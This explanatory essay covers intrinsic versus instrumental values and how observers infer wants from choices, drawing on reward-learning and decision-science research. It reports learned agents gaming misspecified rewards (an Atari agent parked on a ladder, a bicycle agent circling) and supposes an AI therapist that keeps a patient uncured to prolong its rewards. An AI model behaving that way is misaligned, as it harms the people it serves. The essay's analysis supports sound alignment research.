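Sotala proposes that a value is intrinsic if it survives when the original source of reward disappears, and instrumental if it does not. This test is useful for finding out whether a preference still depends on its source, but less reliable for finding out whether the preference is an end. In the program that stores values, the cue keeps its full value for one run after the food stops bringing reward, and then loses it. By Sotala's test, that value would seem intrinsic at first and instrumental soon afterwards, although its role never changed. The test can also make an intrinsic value seem instrumental, as with a mother whose love is intrinsic but would not survive if her child never responded.

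Sotala focused on values that involve liking, because wanting without liking seems closer to compulsion than to what people care about. He called this a preliminary conjecture and said his framework was not yet specific enough to produce new predictions.

### When people choose what counts as reward

Only the programmer can change the program's reward function. People, however, seem able to decide on the spot that something will count as success, and then learn from it much as they learn from money or food.

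In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (2021), McDougle, Ballard and colleagues gave people abstract images as goals. They report that images people had never seen before could take the place of rewards while people learned which actions to choose. The images also produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine system. They had never been paired with money, food or anything else of value, so association alone does not readily explain their effect.

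In earlier experiments, people were usually trying to pick the most rewarding option, so it was often hard to separate reward from success. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated the two by asking people to choose the best option in some cases and the worst in others. Participants' choices and brain activity depended more on how well an option fitted the goal than on how rewarding it was, though the researchers also detected separate signals of expected reward. Some brain activity previously attributed to an option's value may therefore reflect how well the option suits the task.

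#### The cost of a new goal

Learning from a new goal is harder than learning from a familiar reward. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) taught people which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. In some rounds, a correct answer earned a point. In others, participants first saw two abstract images, one labelled the goal and the other the nongoal, and a correct answer made the goal image appear.

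The 54 participants in the first experiment learned less well from goal images than from points, even when the same image was the goal throughout the round. They did worse as the number of different goal images in a round increased from one to four. They only had to remember one goal at a time, and they recognised goal images about as accurately as points, so the difficulty seems to come from working out what counts as good while also learning how to get it.

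In the second experiment, 51 people learned from simple shapes, each in one of two colours and either filled or empty. In some rounds, a single feature, such as being filled, identified the goals. In other rounds, people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. People saw each goal equally often in both kinds of round but learned better when one feature was enough, so repetition alone could not explain the difference.

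Molinaro and Collins propose that people at first hold each goal in working memory, which has limited capacity. If the goals have something in common, people reduce them to a simple rule, such as "filled is good", and store it in long-term memory. They can then recognise success automatically and have more attention left for learning. Molinaro and Collins compare this to a chess player who starts with particular winning positions in mind and later applies a general rule about controlling the centre of the board. They leave open how the brain does this, and say that none of their six experiments rules out every other explanation on its own.

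Participants may not have come to value the images for their own sake. A participant who wanted to do well could have treated the goal image as a sign that she had pressed the right key. The image would then have worked as a reward for learning only because she already wanted to succeed. Molinaro and Collins regard goals of this kind as a third class of reward, alongside things that meet bodily needs and things, like money, that get their value from association.

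A programmer could imitate this with a reward function that takes an outcome and the current goal as inputs and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The function would be fixed, as an innate preference for success might be in people. But the goal would come from instructions or experience, so the function would no longer determine which outcomes the program pursued.

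## An observer who infers wants from choices

An observer can't see a person's reward function directly, so they usually have to infer what she values from her choices. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant watches her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

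### What a choice reveals

People choose partly by what they expect to happen later. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a model in which the appeal of a sequence of events has two parts:

appeal = reward along the way + value of the state it ends in

If one option's appeal exceeds the other's by d, the person chooses it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ). Suppose ice cream gives Alice 1 unit more pleasure than vegetables, but she expects vegetables to bring 3 more units of good health. The appeal of vegetables is then greater by 2, so she chooses them about 88% of the time.

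A common method for inferring rewards from choices assumes that people choose based only on reward. To explain the 88%, it infers that vegetables give Alice 2 units more reward than ice cream, although eating them actually gives her 1 unit less. Observing more of her choices would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that people choose as the model describes, that each choice is between two single steps from the same state, that these comparisons connect all the states, and that the observer has unlimited data. The reward the observer learns then equals the person's value function, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Both steps begin in the same state, so the reward there cancels out and only the value of the next state affects the choice. When people compare longer sequences,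 the observer learns a mixture of reward and value.

### Stuck at the means

Marklund and colleagues use a small example to show how badly this mistake can turn out, even though an agent rewarded for reaching the states Alice values might seem likely to follow much the same path as she would. An agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. At each step that it tries to move on, it has a small probability, ε, of reaching a middle state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, where the reward is M. After the goal it returns to the common state.

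Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on waits an average of 100 steps in the common state and then spends one step in each of the others. It earns 99 in 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

Suppose an observer wrongly credits the middle state with M ÷ 20, which is 5. By this measure, moving on earns (5 + 100) ÷ 102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 5. An agent that maximises the observer's measure will stay there forever. Its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst average possible. Making the goal more valuable does not help, because the mistaken credit grows with it. With this measure, the agent stays in the middle state whenever ε is below 1/19.

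The observer could easily make an error of this size. The goal is one step from the middle state, so the middle state's value is about 97 units above that of the common state. A proxy that is 97% true reward and 3% value is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, traps the agent if M is large enough and ε small enough. If the observer mistakes value for reward entirely, the proof in the paper's extended version (2025) implies that M need only be slightly above 1 when ε is 0.01.

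The theorem about small shares covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit, and where an agent can easily stay in a state that leads to those rewarding states but is itself unpleasant or costly. They acknowledge that a reward function learned in practice is unlikely to be the exact mixture their definition requires.

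One suggestive case comes from 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, and completing the level would end the game. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbed, which suggests that the reward model had assigned the ladder the value of what came after it.

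Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI that learned to treat each short success as a reward might repeat the one-minute exercise forever, because a cured patient would stop coming and the rewards would end. Like Mill's miser, the AI would pursue a means as an end, but it would do so because an observer had misread what the means was for.

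### A bonus that does no harm

An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a task may take a long time to learn, so programmers often reward progress as well. They call this reward shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a case where it went wrong. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

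Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. The programmer assigns each state a number called its potential, Φ (the Greek letter phi), and adds a bonus to the reward for each step:

bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, the cyclist loses as much by riding away from the goal as it gained by riding towards it, so a full circle earns nothing extra. Over a whole run, the bonus for arriving in a state cancels the deduction for leaving it, even when γ is below 1. This leaves only a deduction for the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does, so the same policy is still best.

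The program that moves from a cue to a token and then to food shows the difference between the two kinds of bonus. Food brings a reward of 1 and ends the run, γ is 0.9, and the token has a learned value of 1. Suppose the program is at the token and can either move to the food or stay. The table gives the total discounted reward for each choice.

| What the program does | True reward | Plus 1 for every step that ends at the token | Plus a potential-based bonus, with Φ equal to value |
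|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the food | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays at the token for ever | 0 | 10 | −1 |

With the simple bonus, staying at the token brings 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10, so the program never goes to the food. With the potential-based bonus, each step at the token brings 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, for a discounted total of −1. Going to the food is better by 1, as it was under the true reward.

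Both bonuses are based on the token's value of 1. The simple bonus makes being at the token rewarding in itself, while in the potential-based bonus the token's value serves as a forecast of the food. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one without bonuses that starts with suitably higher or lower value estimates. The potential-based bonus therefore works like initial beliefs about which means are useful, without changing the program's ends.

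This also suggests that it would be safer for an observer to record that choosing vegetables was Alice's better move in that situation than to record that vegetables are rewarding. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Brad Knox and colleagues on rewards that measure how far an action falls short of the best one available. An agent that learned from the exact values of such rewards would still behave optimally, but agents that learned from approximate values did poorly in Knox's experiments.

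### Different wants, same behaviour

An observer cannot detect a potential-based bonus by watching an agent that always acts optimally, because the bonus does not change which behaviour is best. In the table, the program goes to the food whether the total reward for doing so is 1 or 0. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data.

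Skalse and colleagues point out that this is a problem only if the candidates lead to different results for the observer's purpose. A potential-based bonus is harmless when an assistant only has to choose the best action, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know which things Alice values for their own sake, because it changes which steps appear rewarding.

An ambiguity can also be harmless until circumstances change. Suppose a woman books a surprise holiday that is equally likely to be at the beach or in the mountains. She might value the two trips at 9 and 1, or at 5 each. The average is 5 either way, so an observer can't tell from her booking which is true. If the travel agent later lets her pick, she will strongly prefer the beach in the first case and have no preference in the second.

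Alice's assistant has a different problem. Its data point to a single answer, apart from a constant, but the answer is wrong because the assistant misunderstands how she chooses.

### People who choose badly

An observer also has to allow for the mistakes people make when they choose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which is whatever turns those wants into actions. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

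An observer can fit any reward function to any behaviour by assuming a strange enough planner (the process that turns wants into choices). Alice would eat the same meals if she wanted to be healthy and chose sensibly, or if she wanted to be ill and reliably chose the opposite of what she wanted. She would also eat them if she wanted nothing and followed a fixed routine, or if she wanted at each moment only to do exactly what she does.

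Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't work out what Alice wants by preferring the simplest explanation of her choices. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. An explanation in which Alice wants to be ill takes hardly more code than one in which she wants to be well, because the programmer only has to reverse both the reward and the planner. An explanation in which she follows a fixed routine takes little more code than a description of her behaviour, and every explanation has to be able to produce that behaviour anyway.

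A realistic explanation of a person's choices needs extra detail about which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for things, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this extra detail is needed, but they don't prove it. Their results also depend on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language.

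Watching Alice in more situations may not solve the problem, because each explanation can also account for her behaviour there. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. An observer can easily reject the idea that Alice wants to be ill, but will find it harder to decide whether someone who eats ice cream every night while trying to lose weight is making a mistake or doing what she most wants.

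### Separating ends from means

If the observer assumes that Alice chooses fairly sensibly, he can learn more by changing her circumstances. In Marklund and Van Roy's model, two options that lead to the same state have the same future value, so a choice between them depends only on the reward along the way. The assistant could offer Alice ice cream that is as healthy as the vegetables. If she believed it was, she would choose by taste. With the numbers from the earlier example, she would pick the ice cream about 73% of the time.

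The assistant could also run a revaluation test. Suppose Alice learns that her vegetables have no health benefits. If she takes this into account, her chance of choosing them falls from 88% to about 27%. From these figures, the assistant can infer that vegetables were ahead by 2 units overall but are behind by 1 unit on taste, so Alice must have expected 3 units of health benefit. But if Alice chooses out of habit, she may keep eating vegetables and look like someone who loves them.

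Potential-based bonuses are harder to detect in this way because they leave the best choice unchanged in every environment. The observer can rule them out by assuming that reward depends only on the state a person is in, not on the step that took her there. This assumption is plausible for the taste of food but less so for the enjoyment of making progress.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite research that found people often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it. If Alice happily replaces vegetables with any other healthy food, she probably wants them as a means to health. If she refuses, that is weaker evidence that she values vegetables for themselves, since she might distrust the substitutes.

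The assistant could ask Alice. Her answer might show at once whether she chooses for taste or for health, and she could describe choices she has never had to make. But people sometimes give false explanations of their own choices, and the way someone asks can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when researchers described its results in terms of survival instead of deaths, although the probabilities were identical. An explanation is more convincing if it correctly predicts what Alice does when her options change.

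### Inferring one's own values

Alice may not be sure why she chooses vegetables either. Researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that people learn about their own values much as they learn about other facts, using pleasant and unpleasant reactions as evidence.

They give the example of someone who tries escamoles, a food made of ant larvae, without knowing what it is. She enjoys it and concludes that it is good. When she finds out what she ate, she feels disgusted and lowers her opinion. Then she hears that escamoles are healthy and raises it again, because she already values health. Finally, she realizes that eating any insect would disgust her. She decides that her disgust is weak evidence of what she values, and partly ignores it.

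The last step is ordinary reasoning about causes. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 30% chance that escamoles conflict with her values and, independently, a 50% chance that she has an automatic aversion to eating insects. Either would be enough to disgust her. Her disgust raises the probability of a conflict with her values to 0.3 ÷ 0.65, or about 46%. If she then becomes certain that she has the automatic aversion, that alone explains her disgust, and the probability of a conflict returns to 30%.

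This account explains why people say things like "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I didn't." It explains some other changes less well. A person who tries a new food and is disappointed may have learned about the food rather than about her values. Someone who cared about fame at 16 and no longer does at 40 may have been right about her values at both ages. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that people reason as though they had real values to discover, and leave open whether such values exist.

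It is also unclear which of her own reactions a person should ignore. Suppose a woman loves singing but finds it pointless while she is ill. She could conclude that illness is distorting her feelings, or that she values singing only when she is well. Both conclusions fit everything she has felt. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises within one person because she has to decide which of her reactions are errors before she can use the others as evidence.

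### Preferences formed while choosing

Kanwal and Tran question whether there is always a settled preference to infer. They argue that people construct preferences as they deal with other people, tools and institutions. They cite research in which people's preferences between options depended on whether they chose between them, rated them or put a price on them. If a person's ranking depends on how she is asked for it, she may not have had one beforehand.

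This seems most likely when preferences are weak. Kanwal and Tran note that making a choice changes what people want mainly when they were unsure beforehand. Someone who refuses to eat meat however a researcher phrases the question evidently already had a preference. In less clear cases, a researcher could randomly vary which method comes first. If the rankings agreed whatever the order, the methods would probably be measuring preferences that already existed. If the first method influenced later answers, people would seem to be forming their preferences during the study.

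An assistant that acts on its conclusions can change preferences much more than a single question does. Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to consider how a system will affect what people come to want, and whether people would endorse the change on reflection. This standard is hard to apply because the system may also influence what people endorse.

Alice's assistant could make its mistaken belief about her true. Suppose it wrongly concludes that she loves vegetables and serves them every night with a sauce she enjoys. After a year, she may have come to like vegetables for their own sake. An observer who began watching her then would be right that she enjoys them, but wrong to assume that she first chose them for that reason.
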